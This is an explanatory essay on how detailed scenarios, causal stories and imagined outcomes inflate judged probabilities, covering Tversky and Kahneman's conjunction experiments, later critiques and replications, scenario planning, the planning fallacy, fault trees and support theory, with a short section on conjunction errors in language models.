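Professional forecasters also judged a more detailed event to be more likely. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were analysts working for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

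The forecasters also put the chance of a 30% fall in US oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller here because anyone who imagines Americans using much less oil will think of high prices without a reminder.

A motive can have the same effect as a cause. In another problem, 171 students read about Mr. P., a meek, somewhat secretive owner of an import-export company with a conviction for smuggling. They ranked the likelihood of several things a police investigation might find, including that he had killed one of his employees. For half of the students, Tversky and Kahneman added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. The share of students who ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict was 23% without the motive and 50%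 with it. The version with the motive covers fewer possibilities, since he could also have killed the employee out of revenge or in self-defense.

Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive makes an act seem more likely when the motive explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind as soon as someone mentions the act.

Another possible explanation for these results is that people roughly average the probabilities of the two parts, so that adding any likely detail to an unlikely event raises their estimate, whether or not the two are connected. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman described a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked students which was more probable, that a randomly chosen Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. In this group, 58% of them chose the second answer, which breaks the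 rule. Other students chose between Mr. F. having had a heart attack, and Mr. F. having had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr. G., being over 55.

The probability that a random man is over 55 is the same in both versions, but Mr. G.'s age has nothing to do with Mr. F.'s heart, and errors fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks was therefore responsible for about half of the errors, and the rest must have had some other source. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that people may well be averaging the probabilities of the two parts, but this can't be the whole explanation. They also asked 96 students about a runner whose best time for the mile was 4:06, and 48% thought he was more likely to run a fast second half and finish in under four minutes than to do either one. Averaging can't produce that result, because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it.

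### How a cause pulls the estimate up

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who think of a cause and an effect together judge how strongly the cause would produce the effect. Someone who reads about Russia invading Poland and the United States breaking off relations with Russia naturally wonders whether the invasion would lead to the break. The probability of the break given an invasion may be quite high, but the probability of both events is much lower, because it also depends on how likely the invasion is.

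Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance of happening and would lead to a suspension 40% of the time (both figures are invented). The chance of both is 0.4%. A forecaster who starts from the vivid 40% and adjusts down to estimate the chance of both will probably stop too early. Tversky and Kahneman called the higher figure an anchor and thought it raises people's estimates without their noticing.

Tversky and Kahneman checked whether people were answering the wrong question. In a version of the health survey that asked for percentages, 65% of 147 students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. On average, those students estimated that 45% of the men fit both descriptions. They might have been mistakenly estimating what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, but a new group that was asked this question gave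 an average of 59%. The first group's students had therefore not just swapped one question for the other. This is what Tversky and Kahneman would expect if the higher figure was acting as an anchor.

Scenarios are a risky way to estimate probabilities because added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. A plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps makes a good story. The same plan can fail in dozens of ways, each unlikely and dull, but its total chance of failure may be just as high as its chance of success. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to judge success more likely. They gave the example of a lawyer who guesses at unknown facts, such as the motive, which makes the case more coherent but can only make it less probable.

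### What people mean by "probable"

The best-known critic of this research is the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued that most people who get the Linda problem "wrong" are sensibly answering a different question. In ordinary language, "probable" can mean plausible, credible, or supported by evidence. Listeners also assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. The description of Linda would be pointless if the experimenter wanted only the mathematical answer, so people choose a meaning that makes it useful.

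Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't speak German well. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation. The study was small, and because the students explained the word after answering the problem, some may have been describing what they had just done.

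The objection is stronger for Linda than for the forecasts. The people in Istanbul chose from a scale of percentages, where "plausible" is a less natural reading. Tversky and Kahneman had also tried a game that didn't mention probability. They would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and students would win $25 if their chosen sequence came up. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, which brought the mix of colors closer to the die's, but this longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

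Even where Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, and people who call a scenario probable mean that it makes a credible story, someone else may still take their answer as a probability and act on it.

Other critics blamed other words. They suggested that people might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, or take "and" to mean something other than "both." Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, looked back on about a hundred papers on the fallacy since the early 1980s. Researchers had developed many ways to rule out each misreading, and none had made the effect go away. In one such check from the 1983 experiments, Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the physicians whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only symptom, and 60 said no.

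### Counting people instead of judging probabilities

People make this error much less often when they are asked to count cases. Tversky and Kahneman rewrote the health survey to ask how many of 100 men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. The share of people who gave the second group the higher number fell from 65% to 25%, and to 11% when the survey also asked how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that picturing individual men makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that asking about frequencies leaves only the mathematical meaning of "probability".

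In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins describes their 1996 argument. Kahneman and Tversky had asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. Of the students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule that the second number cannot exceed the first. But when different students made the two estimates, the estimate for feminist bank tellers was higher.

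Gigerenzer replied that no individual had been inconsistent, since nobody had seen both questions. Kahneman and Tversky answered that by the same logic, a trial couldn't show that one drug works better than another unless the same patients took both. Collins sides with them, and for forecasting they seem clearly right, because people who read a scenario usually see only the detailed version and aren't asked about the ending alone.

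Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig later ran joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and reported them in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They disagreed partly about the phrase "bank tellers and feminists," which could mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. Hertwig expected the conjunction effect to disappear with the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists." Asking for frequencies didn't remove the effect on its own. But it did disappear with Hertwig's wording in the one experiment without unrelated extra questions, where people estimated that 21 in 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and 22 in 100 were "bank tellers and are feminists."

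Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people and no extra questions, giving each version to different people. On average, people estimated that 10 in 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, 19 were "bank tellers and feminists," and 20 were "bank tellers and are feminists." The clearer wording made no difference this time. The effect did not appear with a second description, of a rebellious dropout named James. People estimated that 18 in 100 men like him were Republicans and about 15 were both Republicans and artists.

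*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, replicated the Linda result again. On a scale from 1 to 6, one group gave an average rating of 2.43 to the probability that Linda was a bank teller, and another group gave 3.38 to the probability that she was a feminist bank teller. A second wave of the survey gave nearly the same result.

These replications used descriptions of people, so they only indirectly support the results on floods and invasions. The failure with James also suggests that not every added detail produces the effect. Tversky and Kahneman chose their problems to produce errors and warned that the results didn't show how common such errors are.

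### Evidence for a detail is different from its probability

In *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007) accept that people make a mistake. They propose that people judge how much the evidence supports a statement, which philosophers call confirmation, instead of how probable the statement is, and that they judge this support well.

Evidence can make a statement more probable than it was and still leave it less probable than another. Suppose that 2% of women Linda's age are bank tellers and 0.2% are feminist bank tellers. After reading Linda's description, a careful reader lowers the first figure to 1% and raises the second to 0.6%. The description has halved the chance that Linda is a bank teller and tripled the chance that she is a feminist bank teller, but the first is still more probable. Someone who chooses the statement whose probability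 rose will pick the wrong answer, even though they have understood the evidence.

News about a firm's lenders may make it several times more likely that they will pull out and ruin the firm, but still leave that outcome less likely than the firm failing for any reason at all.

Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) ran four studies that separated how probable the added detail was from how strongly the evidence supported it. Errors increased with the support rather than the probability. But Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, suspected that the strongly supported details had also been more relevant to the conversation. They made a detail relevant without changing its probability or its support, and errors increased. Support probably matters, but it isn't the only factor.

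### When the added cause is news

A forecaster can also learn something from a detail. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, argue that people in real life expect to learn from events, and so judge how likely something is by how much it would surprise them. Four heads in a row is more surprising than four heads followed by two tails, because it makes people wonder whether the coin is fair. They prove that likelihood in this sense doesn't obey the conjunction rule. They also found that people made fewer conjunction errors when the wording left them nothing to learn or when they had been able to learn how the situation worked.

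Their proof is about surprise, though, whereas a forecast is about probability. Tversky and Kahneman had used almost the same example in 1983 and pointed out that it would be absurd to bet on the less surprising sequence, since four heads followed by two tails can't happen without four heads.

A simpler version of the objection is harder to answer. Some of the analysts in Istanbul may not have thought of Poland when they estimated the chance of a break in relations. The group that read about an invasion would then have known of a possible cause that the first group had missed, and could reasonably have given a higher figure. The mistake would be the first group's low estimate, which left too little probability for causes they hadn't thought of.

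This would also fit Tversky and Kahneman's own findings that a motive has more effect when it isn't obvious and that the price rise, which is obvious, had less. It can't explain the case of Mr. F., where the same students saw both statements and already knew that some men are over 55. It also can't make a scenario more probable than its ending. Someone who reads about Poland and gives invasion and suspension together a 0.47% chance must give suspension alone at least 0.47%.

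A reader who finds a detailed story more convincing than its ending alone should raise her estimate for the ending if the story contains a cause she had overlooked, or lower her estimate for the story if she already knew about the cause. Neither the invasion nor the suspension happened in 1983, but this doesn't show which group was further off, because both groups thought them very unlikely.

### Conjunction errors in language models

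Many people now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for probabilities. These models learn from text that includes many discussions of Linda, so a correct answer to the original problem is weak evidence that a model applies the rule. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers changed the description to state that Linda was active in the feminist movement. The options were "bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement," so the second was certain. OpenAI's model o1 still chose "bank teller," the correct answer to the original problem.

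Some models also made the same mistake as people. In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025), which tested models including ChatGPT-4 and a smaller one from Mistral, models often chose the conjunction because it made the more coherent story. Newer models do better. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 50 conjunction problems to five models from Google, Mistral and Anthropic, which broke the conjunction rule in 0% to 10% of cases.

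The same five models did much worse on another basic requirement, that an outcome's probability should keep moving in the same direction as the evidence for it gets stronger. They got this wrong at rates of 27% to 47%. Cho and Koshiyama also added a single sentence to a scenario, such as that a startup's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, or that she had never run a startup. The probabilities after a favorable and an unfavorable sentence differed by about 21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some difference is reasonable, because experience is evidence of success. Whether 21 points is too many depends on how much more often experienced founders succeed, which the test didn't measure.

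Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe built to make quick choices for other software. They gave Jev a version of the classic problem 500 times, and it chose correctly every time. They then gave it an edited version that also used an occupation and an activist group, and it chose wrongly all 500 times. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was about 95%.

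Imperatrice and colleagues then tested Jev on 30 new scenarios, and 54% of its 15,000 responses were wrong. Jev was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. It was right 52% of the time when the conjunction was the second answer listed and 40% when it was the first, and in two scenarios changing the order took it from always wrong to always right. The researchers don't claim that Jev had memorized the original problem, but they conclude that familiar tests can make a model look much more reliable than it is.

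## How explaining or imagining an event raises its judged probability

In the conjunction experiments, people judged stories that Tversky and Kahneman had written. In other experiments, psychologists gave each person an outcome, asked them to explain or imagine it, and then asked how likely it was. The experimenter's choice of outcome doesn't change how likely it is, so people who explained it and people who explained its opposite should, on average, give it the same probability. Usually, the people who explained it give it a higher one.

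### Explaining an outcome that someone else picked

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

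Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and two colleagues found in 1977 that explaining a possible event in someone's life made the event seem more likely. Psychologists thought explaining did this by supplying causal links. Carroll had some students both imagine and explain an event, and their estimates were no different from those of students who only imagined it. He proposed that people judge an event likely when it comes to mind easily (a shortcut called the availability heuristic), and that imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily.

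In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people evidence for a claim, then discredited that evidence, and found that much of the belief remained. Stanford students read the files of two firefighters, one who had become very good at the job and one who had failed. Each file contained the man's answers to a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. The experimenters had invented two versions of the files. In the version given to half of the students, the good firefighter preferred risk, and in the other he preferred caution.

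In the first experiment, every student who read the files wrote a page explaining the link between risk-taking and success as a firefighter. The experimenters then told two thirds of them that the evidence was fictitious, that chance had decided which version they got, and that nobody running the experiment knew the real relationship. The students then estimated how often good and failed firefighters would choose the risky option in new dilemmas. Ten students who had read no files expected good firefighters to choose it 19 percentage points more often than failed ones. Among students who had been told the evidence was fictitious, those with the risk version expected good firefighters to choose it 32 points more often, while those with the caution version expected them to choose it 5.5 points less often.

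A second experiment, with 60 students, measured how much writing an explanation contributed. Among students who still believed the files, the risk and caution groups were 81 points apart. Telling students the truth reduced the gap to 36 points among those who had written no explanation, but only to 68 among those who had. Students who had written nothing still kept nearly half of the gap, perhaps because people explain things to themselves without being asked. On a more direct question, about how often good and failed firefighters make risky choices in general, writing an explanation made a smaller difference, which could have been chance.

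Keeping some of the belief can be reasonable. Anderson and colleagues accept that an invented case might lead a student to notice a real mechanism, such as the need for courage in a burning building. But the two groups' beliefs had shifted in opposite directions, and the real link can't be both stronger and weaker than students first thought.

Both explanations were easy to write. Students with the risk version often described a firefighter who braves the flames to save people while a timid colleague stands by. Students with the caution version often described one who weighs the dangers before he acts. Several students worried that nobody would believe the opposite link, although the experimenters were convincing other students of it. One, whose files linked success with risk, warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative."

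### Assuming that the outcome is true

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments of this kind and proposes a mechanism. To explain or imagine an outcome, people must temporarily assume it is true and see how well it accounts for what they know. This assumption changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they look for. All three changes favor the assumed outcome over its alternatives, so people end up more confident in it.

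For example, suppose an analyst has to explain how a firm that rents out AI computing will go bankrupt. She starts to think of the firm mainly as a borrower, takes a new loan as a sign of desperation, and looks up the firm's debts rather than its customers. If she had to explain how the firm would prosper, she could think of it as a supplier in a growing market, take the same loan as a sign that lenders trust it, and look up its orders. In either case she considers only how well the facts fit one ending. To estimate the likelihood ratio, she also has to consider how well they fit the other.

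This mechanism would account for why explaining an outcome added nothing to imagining it in Carroll's experiments. Both tasks require people to treat the outcome as true, and Koehler thought that was enough to raise its judged probability. Explaining made more difference to the students who read about firefighters, probably because those who wrote no explanation had only looked for a pattern in two files and had no reason to assume it held for firefighters in general.

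### Explanations offered as evidence

People often offer an explanation as proof. For her book *The Skills of Argument* (1991), the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked people why children fail at school and how they would prove their answer. Many just explained how the cause would work, for example how parents' lack of interest could lead a child to fail. Kuhn called this pseudoevidence, because it doesn't show that this is why children fail. Comparing the children of involved and uninvolved parents would be genuine evidence. Only 66% of the college-educated people and 29% of the others offered any, although they said they knew the subject very well.

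Brem and Rips (1995), in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning*, questioned whether Kuhn's interviewees were unable to tell an explanation from evidence. Few people have data on school failure to hand, so the interviewees may have thought they had to make do with what they knew. Brem and Rips asked 20 people with at least two years of college about 16 such issues. Half of them got Kuhn's wording, and 35% of their classifiable answers were genuine evidence. The other half were asked to describe the ideal evidence, as if they could obtain any information, and 58% of their classifiable answers were genuine evidence.

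Brem and Rips then wrote arguments of several kinds and had students rate their strength on a scale up to 7. The 24 students who saw one argument for each issue rated explanations 4.1 on average and genuine evidence 3.9. Another 20 students, who saw all the kinds of argument side by side, rated explanations 3.1 and genuine evidence 3.7. People can therefore recognize evidence when they have something to compare it with, but someone who hears a single forecast supported by a single story has no such comparison.

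In both experiments the students gave their lowest ratings, about 2.6, to arguments that ruled out rival causes. Brem and Rips thought this was fair, since ruling out one cause doesn't show that another was responsible. But by Bayes' rule, ruling out a rival raises the probability of the remaining explanations, so the students probably undervalued this kind of evidence.

Brem and Rips did not think it irrational to rely on explanations when data are missing. A plausible causal story can narrow a long list of possible causes and suggest what to look for. But people may forget which parts of the story they have only assumed.

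### How scenario planning works

Companies and governments also imagine possible futures on purpose, through scenario planning. US and French government agencies began using it in the 1950s, according to Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. It became well known in business after Shell, an oil company that used it, responded successfully to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, reported using it.

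Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, describe the standard method of scenario planning, intuitive logics. Suppose the managers of the firm that rents out AI computing use it to plan for the next ten years. They list the forces that could affect the firm and draw arrows from causes to effects, which sorts the forces into clusters. Each cluster leads to one outcome, such as how fast the firm can build data centers. For each outcome they choose two values, "the two most extreme, yet still plausible". Then they pick the two clusters that are most uncertain and matter most to the firm.

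If these are the speed of building and the cost of borrowing, there are four combinations, from fast building with cheap credit to slow building with expensive credit. The managers write a story about how the world reached each one. Finally, they check the firm's plans against all four stories and look for plans that would work in most.

The managers use the four stories to see what is possible and to test plans, without estimating how likely each story is. Wright and Goodwin (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, give three reasons for leaving probabilities out. For rare or unprecedented events, there are no past cases against which to check a forecaster's probabilities. People may also give such an event a probability close to zero and then fail to prepare for it. And a story that specifies how many uncertainties turn out has "an infinitesimal likelihood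 of actual occurrence".

Practitioners also hope that asking for plausible futures will lead people to consider more extreme ones than asking for probable futures would. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this on 264 people with university degrees. They showed each person causal diagrams about British house prices and deaths from COVID-19, with a recent figure for each, such as the median house price of £264,244. They then asked for a high and a low value a few months or a year ahead. Some people were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones.

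For house prices, people's high and low values were on average roughly £75,000 apart when they gave probable values, £90,000 when they gave plausible ones and £190,000 when they gave surprising ones. The difference between the probable and plausible ranges was barely statistically significant for house prices and not significant for COVID-19 deaths. People did not give wider ranges when the diagrams had more causes and arrows, although more uncertain steps should make the result harder to predict.

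The participants were not professional planners, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes. But their answers suggest that when a planner calls a scenario plausible, meaning only that it could happen, readers will often think it probably will. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had described a similar confusion in the Linda problem, where people took "probable" to mean plausible.

### What scenarios do to the people who use them

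Because scenario planning requires people to imagine several futures in detail, it could raise their confidence in all of them or make them less sure of any one. Experiments have given conflicting results. In Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), MBA students forecast business figures such as profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges, so they had become less sure. In a 1996 experiment by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, psychology students made forecasts for 50 years ahead, such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who hadn't.

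Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because Schoemaker had no control group or because his students knew more about what they were forecasting.

Schoemaker also ran two experiments on whether people's beliefs were consistent. He concluded that scenarios work by using one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. For example, a manager who is too sure that sales will grow may take a recession seriously only after reading a detailed story about one. The story raises her estimate of a recession by more than it justifies, but if she had underestimated the risk, her new estimate may be more accurate. The same story would mislead a manager whose estimate was already sensible.

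Phadnis and colleagues studied real decisions in workshops where company executives, government planners and other specialists judged possible investments in US ports, railways and highways for the next 30 years. Each expert read one scenario, discussed it with others who had read the same one, and later heard about the rest. At a workshop held by an ocean port, the experts had changed 69% of their judgments by the end of the exercise, but their average confidence stayed at 81%.

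The experimenters assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organization, so which one an expert read was no evidence about the next 30 years, but it still affected what the expert recommended. Of the judgments that changed after one scenario, 47% overall became more favorable to the investment, compared with 63% for investments that the group had found useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had found wasteful. Experts who had been certain at the start changed their minds about half as often as the rest.

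The workshops had no control group, so some of the experts might have changed their answers just because they were answering the same questions again. But that wouldn't explain why the changes followed the scenario.

Using several scenarios may also have had a benefit. At a workshop for a federal agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked the experts to choose between committing money to specific projects and investing more flexibly. The share who preferred the specific projects fell from 65% to 50%. Moving toward flexibility is sensible after learning that several futures are possible, even if no one knows which is most likely.

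Few studies have checked whether what people write in scenarios comes true. For *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (2019), Wicke, Dhami and colleagues asked 40 students at a Turkish university in December 2015 to imagine that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering. The students wrote 135 scenarios for the following six months. Their first scenarios contained 176 forecasts in total, though nobody had asked them for forecasts. Turkey made such a decision a few weeks later, so the researchers checked the forecasts against news reports and other sources and found that 44% had come true.

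That figure is hard to interpret, because the study had no comparison group and 78% of the forecasts were general. One student, for example, wrote that other countries help Syria, which was already almost certain. But the researchers gave 98.5% of the scenarios their top rating for coherence, meaning that the ideas in them didn't contradict one another, so coherence could do little to help a reader pick out the forecasts that would come true.

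### The planning fallacy

People imagine a single future most often when they plan their own work. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they expected to finish their honors theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days, and 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it could. They actually took 55.5 days, and only about 30% finished in the time they predicted.

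People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. A student predicting when she will finish imagines herself doing the reading, writing the chapters and correcting the draft, and adds up the time. Each step is realistic, but the total leaves out many possible delays that are each unlikely, such as an illness or a broken computer. When Buehler, Griffin and Ross had people think aloud while predicting, they talked mostly about their plans and rarely about how long similar tasks had taken them before.

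Imagining the worst case didn't correct the students' forecasts enough, because they imagined a worse version of the same plan. The base rate, meaning how long earlier students took to finish similar theses, would already include delays that nobody had foreseen. Daniel Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo described the same habit in managers, whose forecasts are "anchored on plans and scenarios of success rather than on past results".

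### Vividness and causal structure

A story could persuade people through vivid details, images and emotion, or through its account of what causes what. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on vividness and found little evidence that it alone changes people's judgments, though many psychologists had assumed it did. So a forecaster can't protect herself just by distrusting colorful writing.

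In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate what percentage of analysts' evaluations of an invented company were positive. Participants saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short story supporting it, and were told that it might concern a different company. They then learned for certain which company it concerned. If it was a different one, the information was irrelevant, and their estimates should have returned to their original values.

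After learning that the information was worthless, people who had seen only the recommendation still gave estimates about 1 percentage point off in its direction, while those who had also seen a story were off by 4.2 points. These errors are small, but people were more confident in their estimates when they had seen a story. About a third of the extra error came from people who said that the story had not influenced them. The stories also had a lasting effect when people knew from the start that the information was worthless.

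The findings on vividness are mixed. Stories on video led to an error of 5.2 points, compared with 3.3 for stories in text. But videos also increased the effect of the bare recommendation, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. When the experimenters replaced the stories with more neutral ones, the extra error disappeared, so it mattered a lot whether a story made the company look good or bad. Musolff and colleagues still think vividness plays a role, because a detailed story brings similar companies to mind, good ones if the story is good, and this shifts people's expectations in a way they can't easily undo.

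People can also build a story from plain information. Johnson and Tuckett (2018), in *Asymmetric Use of Information About Past and Future*, asked 225 Americans to predict the share prices of invented companies. Participants expected a rise of 9% over a year when they had no news, a rise of 16% after reading that sales growth had been or would be above average, and a fall of 6% after reading that it had been or would be below average. The news had come out an hour before the quoted price, so the market had already had time to react to it. Participants still extended one sentence of news into a year of success or decline, though they had been told no story about the companies.

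In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) used no imagery. They showed people a table with three columns: a choice (blue or green), a symbol, and an outcome (on or off). In the main version, blue and green each led to "on" exactly half of the time, so the choice made no difference. One symbol appeared only in rows where the choice was blue and the outcome was on. People then decided how often to choose each color. They earned more when the outcome was on, but favoring either color cost money, so the best policy was to choose them equally often.

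In one narrative, the argument for choosing blue more often was that the symbol appears only with blue and that the outcome is always on when the symbol appears. In another, the argument for choosing green more often was that the outcome is always off when the choice is blue and the symbol is missing. Both descriptions were accurate, as anyone could check in the table. The mistake was to treat the symbol as a cause, when it was a result of the choice and the outcome and affected neither.

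People shifted their choices toward whichever color the narrative favored. To rule out the possibility that they were simply obeying the narrative, Charles and Kendall also used tables in which the symbol had nothing to do with the choice or the outcome. In another version, green was better: it led to "on" two thirds of the time, compared with one third for blue. Yet many people who read the narrative favoring blue still chose blue more often.

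Many people also invented false causes without help. When Charles and Kendall paid people to write advice for later participants, about half of the advice claimed a causal link that didn't exist, and about 15% of it closely resembled the narrative favoring blue. People who wrote or received such advice made the same mistake in their own choices.

When people read both narratives together, their choices fell between the ones they made after reading either alone. The rival narrative undid part of the first one's effect, although nobody had told them that either was wrong. In a follow-up, 92% gave some probability to both causal accounts. The investors whom Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett studied had instead acted as if the more likely of two policies were certain. Those investors may have had to keep the less likely policy in mind on their own, whereas Charles and Kendall showed people both narratives.

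## Why rival explanations are missed, and what happens when people list them

Charles and Kendall's participants gave some probability to both causal accounts after the experimenters showed them both. A forecaster usually has to think of rival accounts herself, and people rarely notice when one is missing.

### Missing branches

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system might fail. The failure goes at the top, and each branch below it is a category of causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew one for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

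People who saw the full tree put 8% of failures under "all other problems" and a combined 39% under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 47% under "all other problems". They put 14% there and assigned the other 33 points to the branches they could see, which raised the battery's share from 26% to 43%. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, should have put 61% under "all other problems" but put 23%.

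Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did the same. They gave 22% to all the causes missing from a short tree, but 44% when they saw those causes listed, even though they certainly knew that starter motors and ignition systems fail.

In these experiments, people estimated the catch-all category "all other problems" at between a third and a half of its correct size. Some of this underestimate may have been reasonable, since someone who finds no branch for the starting system might count a bad starter motor as a battery problem. But such regrouping can't explain why a branch seemed more important when Fischhoff and colleagues showed it as two separate branches.

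### Predicting from a cause and diagnosing from an effect

People forget rival causes more easily when they predict an effect from a cause than when they infer a cause from an effect. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010), in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested this on 265 mental health practitioners. Some of them read that a Ms. Y had depression and rated how likely she was to be lethargic, on a scale from 1 to 10. The next day they rated it again, knowing that she had no other condition that could make her lethargic. The second rating should have been lower because other causes had been ruled out, but the averages were nearly the same, at 6.9 and 6.8.

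The other practitioners reasoned from the symptom to the illness. In that direction, ruling out other causes should make depression more likely, and the average rating rose from 5.9 to 6.7.

The same pattern was stronger among 75 Brown University students, who rated likelihoods from 0 to 100 in an experiment about people's goals and how they reach them. Ruling out other causes raised their diagnoses from 55 to 83 but left their predictions at 59. Their diagnoses were also weaker when the other possible causes were strong, as they should be, but the strength of those causes did not affect their predictions.

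Fernbach and colleagues think that people predict by starting from the cause they already have and imagining one mechanism. To make a diagnosis, people have to ask what else could have produced the effect. Fernbach said in an announcement by Brown University (2010) that people making judgments "fail to consider hypotheses beyond the one they have in mind".

This kind of neglect makes people underestimate how likely an outcome is. A doctor who thinks only about an old patient's weak heart, and not about the other things that could kill him, will overestimate his chance of living another five years. This is compatible with the conjunction experiments, in which mentioning a cause made its effect seem more likely. People can overestimate the chance that lenders will pull out and ruin a firm while underestimating the chance that the firm will fail for any reason.

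A forecaster could imagine that the outcome has happened and ask how likely it is that her cause was responsible, instead of asking whether her cause would lead to the outcome. This won't always be enough to make her consider other causes. When Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2016) let people look up whatever information they wanted for a diagnostic problem, most did not look for information about the alternative without being prompted.

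Considering one explanation at a time is often reasonable. In *Selective hypothesis testing*, Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues attribute many errors to this habit, but they also think it is efficient and leads to satisfactory judgments in many situations. Someone whose car won't start on a cold morning loses little by trying the battery first. The habit does more harm when people can't test the first explanation before acting on it.

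### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of these effects. On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is

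P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. The important assumption is that spelling out the parts of a possibility can only add to its support or leave it unchanged. "The car has some other problem" gets less support than "the car has a problem with the starter, the ignition or a vandal".

Suppose an analyst is judging whether a firm that rents out AI computing will fail. In this invented example, the support for "fail" is 30 and for "survive" 70, so she gives failure a probability of 30%. Then someone asks her about failure because of refused permits, nervous lenders or falling demand, and those three causes have supports of 15, 20 and 15. The support for failure is now 50, so she gives it a probability of 50 / (50 + 70), or 42%.

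If the question had instead listed ways the firm could survive, such as growing demand, cheaper credit or a sale to a larger company, the support for survival might have risen from 70 to 100. The probability of failure would then be 30 / 130, or 23%. If the question had listed ways to fail as well as ways to survive, it would be 50 / 150, or 33%. She has learned nothing new about the firm in any of these cases.

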